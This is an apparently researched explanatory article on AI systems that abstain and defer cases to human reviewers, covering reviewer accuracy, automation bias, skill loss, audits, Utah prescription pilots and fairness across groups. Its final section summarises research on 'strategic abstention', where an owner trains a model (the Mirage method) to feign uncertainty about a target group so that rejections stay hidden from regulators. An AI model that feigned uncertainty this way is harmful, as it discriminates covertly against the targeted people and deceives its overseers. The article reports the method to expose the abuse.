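Jabbour and colleagues treat this split as exploratory and did not test it for significance because the subgroups were too small. The experienced clinicians were also older, more often male, and more often physicians than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, so any of these differences could explain the result. The survey question was about decision support tools in general, not all of which use AI.

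A survey of written cases also lacks the pressure of a ward, where clinicians may work more carefully or rely more on the tool. Each clinician saw only three cases that involved a deferral, so the survey cannot show whether the effect fades with practice. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would also withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

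### Volunteers looking for animals

Bondi and colleagues asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The animals can be distant, camouflaged or only partly in the frame. The researchers chose 80 photographs that an AI system had deferred, selected so that the AI's prediction was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with the AI's prediction, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, and 20 with both.

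Participants judged 58.4% of photographs correctly when they saw no message and 61.9% when they saw only the deferral note, a significant gain. Accuracy was about 59% with both the note and the AI's prediction, and lowest, at about 56%, with the prediction alone. Showing the prediction without the note raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. Participants already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right, so its correct predictions changed fewer answers than its wrong ones.

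Bondi and colleagues suspect that the deferral note helped because participants realised that the photograph was hard and concentrated more, but they did not record how long people looked. Participants did not know that the AI had deferred every photograph, so they may have assumed that those with no message were easy and looked at them less carefully. If so, part of the gain came from carelessness with the photographs that had no message, and a team that reviews only deferred cases should not expect the same benefit.

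The clinicians may have fared worse for several reasons. The photograph task had only one question, so no other predictions competed for attention. Looking longer at a photograph can reveal an animal on the horizon, but a clinician may gain little from rereading a patient's record. Bondi and colleagues also report accuracy without separating missed animals from false sightings. Their photographs were balanced between the two answers, so a drift towards "no animal" could have caused more misses and fewer false sightings with little change in accuracy, much as a similar drift did in the clinicians' diagnoses.

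Their comparison also differed. Participants in the no-message condition had already learned about the AI and practised with it, whereas the clinicians did their first three cases before they had seen the tool, knowing only that the survey was about how they might use decision support tools. Bondi and colleagues warn that their results are unlikely to carry over to other datasets, uses of AI or levels of expertise. Two specialists who took the same survey also did better with the deferral note, but two people are too few to settle the question.

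Both experiments support withholding doubtful predictions from the reviewer. So does a large 2023 experiment by Noti and Chen on risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial, summarised in *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026). Participants first estimated the risk themselves, and the system showed its risk score only when the score was predicted to be more accurate than their estimate. Their final predictions were better than those of people who always saw the score.

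Reviewers can also be much less accurate on deferred cases than on the full range of cases. Individual volunteers who had labelled the wider collection of photographs were right about 96% of the time, while participants who saw only deferred photographs were right about 60% of the time. This gap exaggerates the effect of deferral, because the two groups were different people and the researchers had deliberately included many photographs that the AI got wrong. But without seeing predictions, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI classified correctly and only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. A deployer who used the 96% figure to calculate whether review breaks even would badly overestimate what reviewers can add.

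### A queue with no easy cases

Bondi and colleagues estimate that a person needs five to ten seconds for a difficult photograph and one second for an easy one. Their system would defer about 1,000 of the 109,000 photographs that arrive each month, which they say would take at most three hours to review, compared with 302 hours for the full set. But they calculate the 302 hours using ten seconds for every photograph. At one second for the easy ones, the full set would take about 33 hours, so the system would spare people 99% of the photographs but only a little over 90% of the review time.

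If a system defers half of all cases, and those take five times as long to judge as the rest, the reviewers still have five-sixths of their original work. A deployer who halved the review team would soon have a growing backlog.

People can benefit when an AI selects the cases they handle. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) reports that Hemmer and colleagues found better performance and higher satisfaction when an AI delegated cases to people, whether or not they knew about the delegation. Reviewers may find their work easier and more rewarding when the system passes them cases that suit them, but this isn't assured when it simply passes on the cases that are difficult for it.

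Deferral also changes how common each correct answer is among the cases people review. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three common deferral methods for detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed one. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of the images with a collapsed lung. If the condition was as rare in the test images as in the training images, it appeared in 12% to 16% of the images sent to reviewers, four or five times its share of all images.

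Software that only clears normal cases has a milder version of this effect. If 1% of people have a disease and the software correctly clears half of everyone, the rate among the rest is 2%.

By concentrating the cases with disease, deferral might help reviewers miss fewer of them. Psychologists have found that people searching images miss more targets when the targets are rare, a pattern called the prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues cite evidence of it among airport security screeners and in breast cancer screening.

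Pesenti and colleagues then tested the effect of the mix of classes itself. They showed each of 226 people 150 images of galaxies and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. One group saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, another saw 90% smooth and the last saw 90% non-smooth. All the groups' images came from the same pool, which a deferral method had passed to humans, so the difficulty stayed the same.

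People did worst on whichever galaxy type was most common in their queue, which is the opposite of the prevalence effect. Their accuracy on smooth galaxies was 79% when these were rare, 72% when they made up half the queue and 62% when they made up 90% of it.

People in the mostly smooth queue were still right on 86% of the few non-smooth galaxies. With both types weighted equally, their accuracy was 74%, close to the balanced group's 75%, and the researchers found no significant overall difference between the groups in their statistical model. But nine out of ten cases in that queue were smooth galaxies, which people judged badly, so their accuracy on the whole queue was only 65%. An evaluation that weighted both types equally would miss most of this drop in accuracy.

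A likely explanation is that people expected a more even mix. Before starting, they had seen six examples of each type, and nobody told them what proportions to expect. In the unbalanced queues, the longer someone had been giving the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. Students do something similar in multiple-choice tests when the same option seems to be correct too many times in a row. The researchers treat this explanation as tentative, but if it is right, telling reviewers what mix to expect, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest, may be enough to fix the problem. Professional reviewers who learn the outcomes of their cases may also adjust without help.

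### Fatigue

There is little direct evidence on whether reviewing only hard cases all day tires people enough to affect their accuracy. Pesenti and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy across three blocks of 50 images, in any group. But they had chosen 150 images partly to avoid tiring people, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers who work full shifts.

Abstention may even relieve some people when the AI only advises and the person makes every decision, because weighing a recommendation against one's own judgement takes effort. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance. One group received AI advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions, chosen at random. Both groups received advice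 on the last two decisions, and the study measured how often people changed their answer to match it.

Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, acceptance was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% with occasional abstention. Among everyone else, it was 73.4% and 68.1%. That fall was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two kinds of user was. Answers to a final questionnaire suggest that abstention reduced the mental burden on the self-rated experts. When the system abstained, the less confident users still had to make the decision, but without its help.

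The comparison slightly favours abstention because, on the two decisions where one group got no advice, the other group's AI recommended a different option that was no better than the best alternative. Some people who had already chosen well therefore faced a pointless disagreement. The experiment also lasted only about 15 minutes, and it measured the burden of handling advice, which a reviewer who receives only deferred cases doesn't get.

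### Skill loss

Reviewers could also lose skill over months or years, because the system answers the easy cases that show what normal looks like and let trainees practise with little risk. The best-known evidence of skill loss after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months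 after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more often male, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

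The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed over those months could have caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Sánchez reviewed the wider research on whether relying on AI harms clinicians' performance and concluded that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

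A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before AI was introduced and in 30.0% after it was removed. Six got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

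Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian measure also excluded growths under 5 millimetres, and some of the Polish decline could have been in small adenomas. A modest loss is also possible in the Norwegian trial, because its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a growth to 12% higher odds.

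How far this applies to deferral depends on the workflow. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that he thought overreliance on the AI was part of the cause. Doctors who grow used to a machine that marks growths for them may search less thoroughly when it is off. The same could happen to clinicians like those in Jabbour and colleagues' survey, who see the AI's predictions for some diagnoses but not for others. It is less likely to happen to reviewers who receive only deferred cases without predictions, because they have no AI output to rely on and get constant practice at hard decisions.

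Those reviewers lose the easy cases instead. Neither colonoscopy study tested the effect of that, because the doctors still examined every patient themselves. Experienced reviewers may be able to draw on what they learned before the system arrived. Trainees who start afterwards will not have that experience, so a deployer may need to send them some cases the system could have answered and pay for those reviews as training.

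## Why the answered cases get less checking

In the 10,000-case example, the system makes 50 errors in the 5,000 cases it answers. Whether anyone finds them depends on how carefully people check those answers, and heavy abstention could plausibly make people check less.

People who see a system decline half its cases may conclude that its answers to the other half are safe, and so check them less carefully. The system made its errors in that half with high confidence, so its confidence score gives little warning of them, and people miss more. People don't learn from the errors they miss, so the answers continue to look safe.

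The only certain step in this argument is that errors among answered cases are confident ones, because the system answers only when its score is above the threshold. There is also good experimental evidence that people miss errors in automated output they are supposed to judge for themselves, though nearly all of it comes from systems that answer every case.

There is only thin, mixed evidence that abstention itself makes people trust the remaining answers more. In Wolczynski and colleagues' finance experiment, people who rated their own skills highly accepted more advice from an AI that sometimes abstained, but other people did not. In Jabbour and colleagues' survey, clinicians were about as accurate on the predictions they saw whether or not the AI withheld others. But about nine in ten of those predictions were correct, so a small drop in vigilance would have been hard to detect. The idea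 that people can't correct their trust without feedback is an inference from experiments in which they did get feedback.

### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated output less carefully because the system is usually right. Automation bias can mislead even someone who checks carefully. A radiologist who barely looks at a scan because the software called it normal may be complacent. One who notices a suspicious shadow but clears the scan because the software called it normal shows automation bias.

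Researchers usually treated automation complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the studies of both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed a single model based on attention. Complacency appears when people handle several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It affects experts as well as novices.

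A reviewer who must decide the deferred cases and also monitor the answered ones has a workload that encourages complacency. The deferred cases are hard and each needs a decision, while the answered cases already have one, so checking them is easy to put off. Raising the abstention threshold makes the answers somewhat more accurate, but it also adds to this workload. No experiment in the evidence reviewed here has measured this trade-off directly.

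Complacency and automation bias also have different remedies. More time and fewer competing tasks should reduce complacency, but they may do little for someone with automation bias, who has already looked at the evidence. The deployer may instead need to hide the system's answer until that person has formed a view.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The clearest figures on automation bias come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows the share of mammograms that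 the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms, so the radiologists had more reason to be suspicious than people who check a system that is wrong 1% of the time. The effect could therefore be larger in practice. It could also be smaller, because no patient's care depended on the radiologists' ratings.

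In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time without the marks and 23.3% with them. The fall was smaller among moderately experienced readers, from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that experience removes the effect, especially since experience did not remove it for Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists. The result also concerns false alarms, which give a reader something specific to inspect and reject, whereas a scan that software wrongly clears has no mark to inspect.

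Warnings do not reliably help. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

AI output can also reassure people without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had drawn attention to something they had missed, and others said they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. Someone who glances at an answered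 case and agrees with the system could likewise become more certain without finding any new evidence.

It is harder to say why people go along with a wrong answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That measure can include residents who would have made the same mistake unaided. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that such errors often look like complacency when they really come from more complex reasoning under uncertainty. For example, someone who cannot tell whether a faint mark is a tumour may reasonably give weight to a system with a good record.

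### Learning when not to trust a confident system

People can learn to correct for a system's misplaced confidence if they find out when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately, repeating this 50 times. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

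The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the AI's confidence score, but the AI was right half the time for everyone. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| AI's stated confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

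People accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. The reversed score was much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who saw it judged at most 60% of the last 20 trials correctly.

Li and Steyvers then fitted a learning model to these judgements. It suggests that people started out too trusting, expecting an AI that stated 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. When the AI was overconfident, its errors changed people's general level of trust faster than its correct answers did.

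People miss those confident errors when they stop checking answered cases. Each participant saw about 25 errors in a session that typically took nine minutes. At a selective risk of 1%, someone would have to check about 2,500 answers, and catch every error, to see as many. If they checked only 50, they would have a 60% chance of seeing no errors.

Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, but they did not test this. Some errors in answered cases are discovered later, when a customer complains or a patient falls ill. By then, the person who glanced at the case may have seen thousands of others, and may never hear about the error. Feedback on deferred cases doesn't replace the missing feedback, because it covers only cases where the system was unsure.

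### When a glance is enough

Suppose people still glance at all 5,000 answers. If they check carefully and catch 80% of the 50 errors, 10 remain, compared with 35 if they check carelessly and catch 30%. The deployer sees only the errors they catch, which would be 40 in the first case and 15 in the second. If it treats these as the total, it will estimate the selective risk at 0.8% or 0.3%, so the system will look more accurate when people check it less carefully.

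Less checking is sometimes the right choice. If each error costs $200, the 25 extra errors that careless checkers miss cost $5,000, or $1 per answer. If careful checking costs over $1 more per answer than a glance, the glance is cheaper overall. Fully reviewing every answer at $10 each would cost $50,000 and, at an 80% catch rate, prevent only $8,000 worth of errors.

By the same reasoning as the rule for deferring a single case, a $10 review that catches 80% of $200 errors saves money only when the probability of an error is above 6.25%. If an error cost $20,000, as a missed disease might, the break-even probability would be 0.0625%, and reviewing every answer would save money even at a selective risk of 1%.

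Less checking is a problem only when the error rate and the stakes justify more checking than people do. Radiologists in German breast screening spend less time on scans that software has tagged as normal, which could be a sensible use of their time. Reading speed alone cannot show whether they check too little.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that the mean time to double-read an examination fell from 21 seconds to 13 with AI support. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the radiologists found, fell by 7%, while specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose by 28%. This pattern would be expected if the radiologists had simply become more reluctant to flag anything. Whether the change is a loss depends on how many extra false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer. The test set contained far more cancers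 than ordinary screening does. In an earlier study, reading was slower with AI, at 72 seconds compared with 63.

To tell efficient checking from complacency, a deployer needs to know how often the answers are wrong and what share of the errors its checkers catch.

### Random blind audits

An audit can measure how often the answers are wrong. The deployer picks answered cases at random, because cases picked after a complaint will not be typical. Reviewers then decide them without seeing the system's output, which prevents automation bias. If the deployer also mixes the audited cases into the ordinary queue, reviewers cannot tell them from deferred ones and have no reason to take less care.

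The number of checks depends on how low an error rate the deployer wants to demonstrate. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the number of error-free checks needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below a given level:

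| Error rate | Error-free checks needed | Cost at $10 a check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $3,000 |
| 0.5% | 600 | $6,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $300,000 |

If the auditors find one error, they need about 4,700 checks instead of about 3,000 to support the claim that the error rate is below 0.1%. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, would make at least one error in 3,000 checks 78% of the time.

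The rule assumes that auditors catch every error. If they catch only 30%, then 3,000 clean checks show only that the error rate is below about 0.33%. It also assumes that the system does not change, so a major update restarts the count.

Audits are much more expensive when a disease is rare, because most people checked at random are healthy. To show that software wrongly clears fewer than 1% of ill people, a deployer needs to check about 300 ill people and find that the software cleared none of them. If 1% of those screened are ill, finding 300 takes about 30,000 examinations.

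Audits also make people with deferred cases wait longer. In the queueing example, with an abstention rate of 50%, auditing 10% of the answers adds five cases an hour, which doubles the average time to a decision to 12 minutes. At $10 each, the audits cost $5,000 per 10,000 cases, and the deployer would need 60,000 cases to reach 3,000 checks. In return, the deployer gets correct answers it can use to retrain the system, and its reviewers see some of the easy cases that they would otherwise miss.

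### Planted test cases

A deployer can measure how many errors its checkers catch by planting cases with answers it knows are wrong. If checkers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate is about 30%, give or take nine points. The deployer can then use that rate to estimate how many real errors there are. If the same checkers found 15 real errors, the true total is probably nearer 50.

Planting errors takes much less work than an audit, because it adds only 100 quick checks. But the estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the deployer will underestimate how many real errors its checkers miss.

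Planting 100 errors among 5,000 answers also triples the share of wrong answers, from 1% to about 3%. The prevalence effect suggests that people find errors more easily when errors are more common, so the test may overstate how well checkers normally do. Continuing to plant errors may help the deployer, because checkers will have more reason to stay alert. Someone must also make sure that nobody acts on a planted answer, which is harder in a hospital than in an office that sorts documents.

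### Staged release

In a staged release, people check every output at first and check fewer as evidence builds up. Utah authorised a release of this kind in October 2026 for Nolla Health, whose AI issues first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the programme excludes severe acne.

In Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly reviews of this sample, but ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which draws on the company's announcement, describes a 10% sample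 each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

ABC News also reports that moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious adverse event show that the rate is below about 3%, and 500 show that it is below about 0.6%. That may be enough for acne creams but would be poor reassurance for a drug that could kill.

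The agreement target is also a loose test with 100 cases, because five disagreements are compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The physicians are approving prescriptions the AI has already written, so automation bias could raise the agreement rate. The company says two physicians review each prescription independently in the first stage, but that would not remove the bias if both see the AI's choice. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, but the same bias could have raised that figure unless they decided before seeing the recommendation.

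An earlier Utah pilot gives some idea of how much checking a staged release requires. Doctronic, another health technology company, uses AI to renew patients' existing prescriptions for $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and later they check a random sample of about 10%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement in the first stage, then more than 99% on 1,000 requests that clinicians review afterwards. Four disagreements in 250 would meet the first target, but the true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.6%.

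The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that clinicians were still authorising every request after about three months. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefit either, because most of those measurements were due in later stages. Until then, someone has to pay clinicians to approve work that the AI was meant to do for them.

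The results can also depend on who does the checking. In the pilot's first five months, the AI's decisions generally matched physicians' judgement. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review.

The consumer group Public Citizen also warns, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), that human review in such pilots becomes episodic instead of continuous. A random 10% sample can still give a good estimate of the error rate if enough patients use the service. But it leaves nine in ten prescriptions without a routine check, and a patient who gets a wrong one may have to notice and report the problem before a physician reviews it.

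## Who is abstained on most, and institutions that fake uncertainty

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 cases come from a minority group. The system answers 300 of them and gets 30 wrong, and it answers 4,700 of the other 9,000 and gets 20 wrong. The total is still 50 errors in 5,000 answers, so the vendor can advertise a 1% error rate. But the error rate is 10% for the minority group and 0.4% for everyone else. People in the minority group also wait more often, because the system defers 70% of their cases and 48% of the others.

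A gap like this can arise unintentionally, but an institution can also create one on purpose by lowering its system's confidence in predictions about people it would rather not serve.

### How a higher threshold can hurt one group

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested abstention on five datasets in which models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

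Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often missed out. In MultiNLI, a language test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the model can use negation words as a shortcut. The two groups that started with the lowest accuracy fared very differently:

| Group | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|
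| Lowest | 65% | 75% |
| Second lowest | 77% | 95% |

Abstention cut the second group's error rate by more than three-quarters but the first group's by less than a third. When the task was to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. That group tends to be blond men, who appeared in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. On the chest X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

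To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each answer a margin, which equals the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. A threshold of 1 removes every answer with a margin between −1 and 1. This leaves only confident answers, both right and wrong, so a group's accuracy rises only if abstention removes a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

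Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on 1 for a majority of 90% and on −0.25 for a minority of 10%. A threshold of 1 then has these effects:

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no abstention | 84% | 40% | 80% |
| Accuracy with a threshold of 1 | 96% | 32% | 91% |
| Coverage with a threshold of 1 | 52% | 33% | 50% |

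The system looks much better overall, while the minority's share of all errors rises from 30% to 53%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetrical curves that meet a mild condition on their shape, raising the threshold helps a group whose accuracy starts above 50% and hurts one whose accuracy starts below it.

A group that starts above 50% accuracy can still fall further behind. As a benchmark, the researchers used a hypothetical system that gives as many right and wrong answers as the real one but abstains without regard to group. In the bell-curve example, the benchmark system would raise the minority's accuracy to 65%, while the real one lowers it to 32%. On the real datasets, the worst groups did substantially worse than they would have under the benchmark.

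Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that is applied during training, before anyone sets a threshold. They trained models to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, which made accuracy much more equal at full coverage. Raising the threshold then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets. The method requires training data with group labels, which developers often lack.

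### Who waits for review

People who are rare in the training data may be deferred more often, because the model has fewer examples to learn from. When Pesenti and colleagues removed training examples of one class of tweet from a hate-speech dataset, that class's share of the deferred tweets rose from about half to about 90%. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns of a similar effect on small subgroups of people. Its method uses evidence from the larger groups they belong to, so a small sample alone is not a reason to abstain.

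The language someone writes in can also matter. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) took 3,017 English texts and generated versions in Tamil and in the mixture of Tamil and English that many people use online. They ran every version through a filter that allows a text, flags it as hateful or sends it to a reviewer. They had set the filter's thresholds on English.

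| | English | Tamil-English mix | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| Hateful texts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

The filter treated 26.5% of the texts differently when they were in mixed language. For example, it allowed the statement that Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group in English but flagged it in the mixture. If a platform held posts for review and each review took a day, the average delay per post would be 3.3 hours in English, 7.1 hours in the mixture and 15.3 hours in Tamil. The gap would widen if fewer reviewers could read Tamil. But the filter also let through less hate speech in both Tamil versions, which could benefit the same communities.

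These figures are not an estimate for real posts, because the texts were machine-generated and the researchers discarded about a quarter of the candidates. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues warn that more review could concentrate delay and scrutiny on people who mix languages, but they did not measure either. Results also depended heavily on the model. With another detector, the review rate was slightly lower for mixed language than for English, but the share of harmless texts it flagged rose from 2.9% to 43.6%, which a platform monitoring only its review rate would have missed.

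The researchers also tried sending a text to review whenever the English and mixed versions led to different actions. This cut false flags on mixed-language texts from 10.4% to 4.6% but raised the review rate from 29.7% to 35.5%, so more texts had to wait for a decision. To use this method, a real platform would first have to translate each post.

Unequal deferral can be fair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studies software that predicts whether students will answer mathematics questions correctly. The software abstained on 19–22% of predictions in each gender group, but its rates differed more by age, at 15–18% for students in Years 5 to 8 and 22–29% for those in Years 9 to 11. According to the paper, this is probably because older students get harder questions. If a reviewer would do better than the system on those cases, deferring more of them helps the older students, and forcing equal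 rates would lead to more wrong predictions about them.

### Separate rules for each group

A deployer can set the share of cases that the system answers in each group. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) derives the most accurate way to do this while giving every group the same rate of positive answers, such as loan approvals. The system abstains when its estimated probability falls within a band whose position and width differ by group.

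They prove that the shares will be close to their targets however poor the underlying model is, if the deployer has enough data from each group, even if unlabeled. With two groups and 10,000 examples from each, their formula puts each group's coverage within about 2.4 percentage points of its target, with 95% confidence. The model may not need to abstain often. On a German credit dataset, abstaining on 1% of applicants kept the original model's accuracy and made approval rates for men and women much more equal, although results varied because the dataset has only 1,000 people.

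This rule does not guarantee equal error rates, and it covers only answered cases. A lender could approve men and women at equal rates in those cases, then reject most of the women whom the system deferred. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that their method assumes accurate and fair treatment of deferred cases. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstention lowered error rates but did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups.

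Another kind of rule limits the error rate in every group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single threshold can fail. With a threshold set to keep errors on answered questions below 10%, the error rate exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. The paper's method gives each group its own threshold and accepts it only if a statistical upper bound on the group's error rate is below the limit. If a group has too little data, the system uses the threshold of a broader group.

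On a set of school science questions, two small language models stayed within the limit for every group in all 500 trials. But coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. At $10 a review, the extra abstentions would add $22,000 to $37,000 per 10,000 cases. On a harder test, one of the models abstained on everything.

Proving an error limit for several groups at once takes more data than proving it for one. To show with 95% confidence that one group's error rate is below 10%, a deployer needs 29 answers without an error. To show it for five groups together, it needs 44 from each, because every extra group adds another chance that a lucky sample makes an error rate look lower than it is. Groups with higher error rates also need stricter thresholds, so they get fewer answers. In the bell-curve example, no threshold would bring the minority's error rate below 10%,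 so the system would have to defer the whole group.

Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, aim to prevent unnecessary abstention instead. They build one classifier with a low overall error rate. On each group, it abstains barely more often than the best abstaining classifier for that group from a chosen family. The groups can overlap, so the guarantee can cover women, older people and older women at once. However, someone has to list the groups in advance, and the experiments used synthetic data.

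The word "barely" also hides a problem for small groups. Casacuberta and Kanade measure the permitted excess as a share of the whole population, so if that excess is 1%, the system could abstain on every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population and stay within the limit.

A rule that treats groups equally can still lead people to make unequal decisions. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, gave people sets of possible answers from an AI, with larger sets when it was less certain. Adjusting the sets to contain the right answer equally often for every group increased the disparities in people's decisions, while making the sets equally large reduced them. Deployers therefore need to compare final decisions between groups, as well as the system's statistics.

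### Uncertainty as an excuse

An institution can also use abstention to avoid serving people, which *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls strategic abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away a certain group. Open rejections could alert a regulator, so the lender labels these applicants "uncertain" and sends them to a slow, demanding review. Many give up, and the lender never has to record a rejection. Similar abuse is possible wherever a score decides who gets extra scrutiny, as in government tools that sort visa and marriage applications.

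The researchers developed a training method called Mirage to show that this is feasible. Outsiders can force a system to abstain by tampering with its inputs or training data, but an owner using Mirage doesn't need to tamper with either because they control the training. The owner first trains an ordinary model and then chooses a target group. In a second round, the owner trains the model as usual on everyone else, but for the target group trains it to spread probability almost evenly over the possible outcomes, with slightly more on the correct one.

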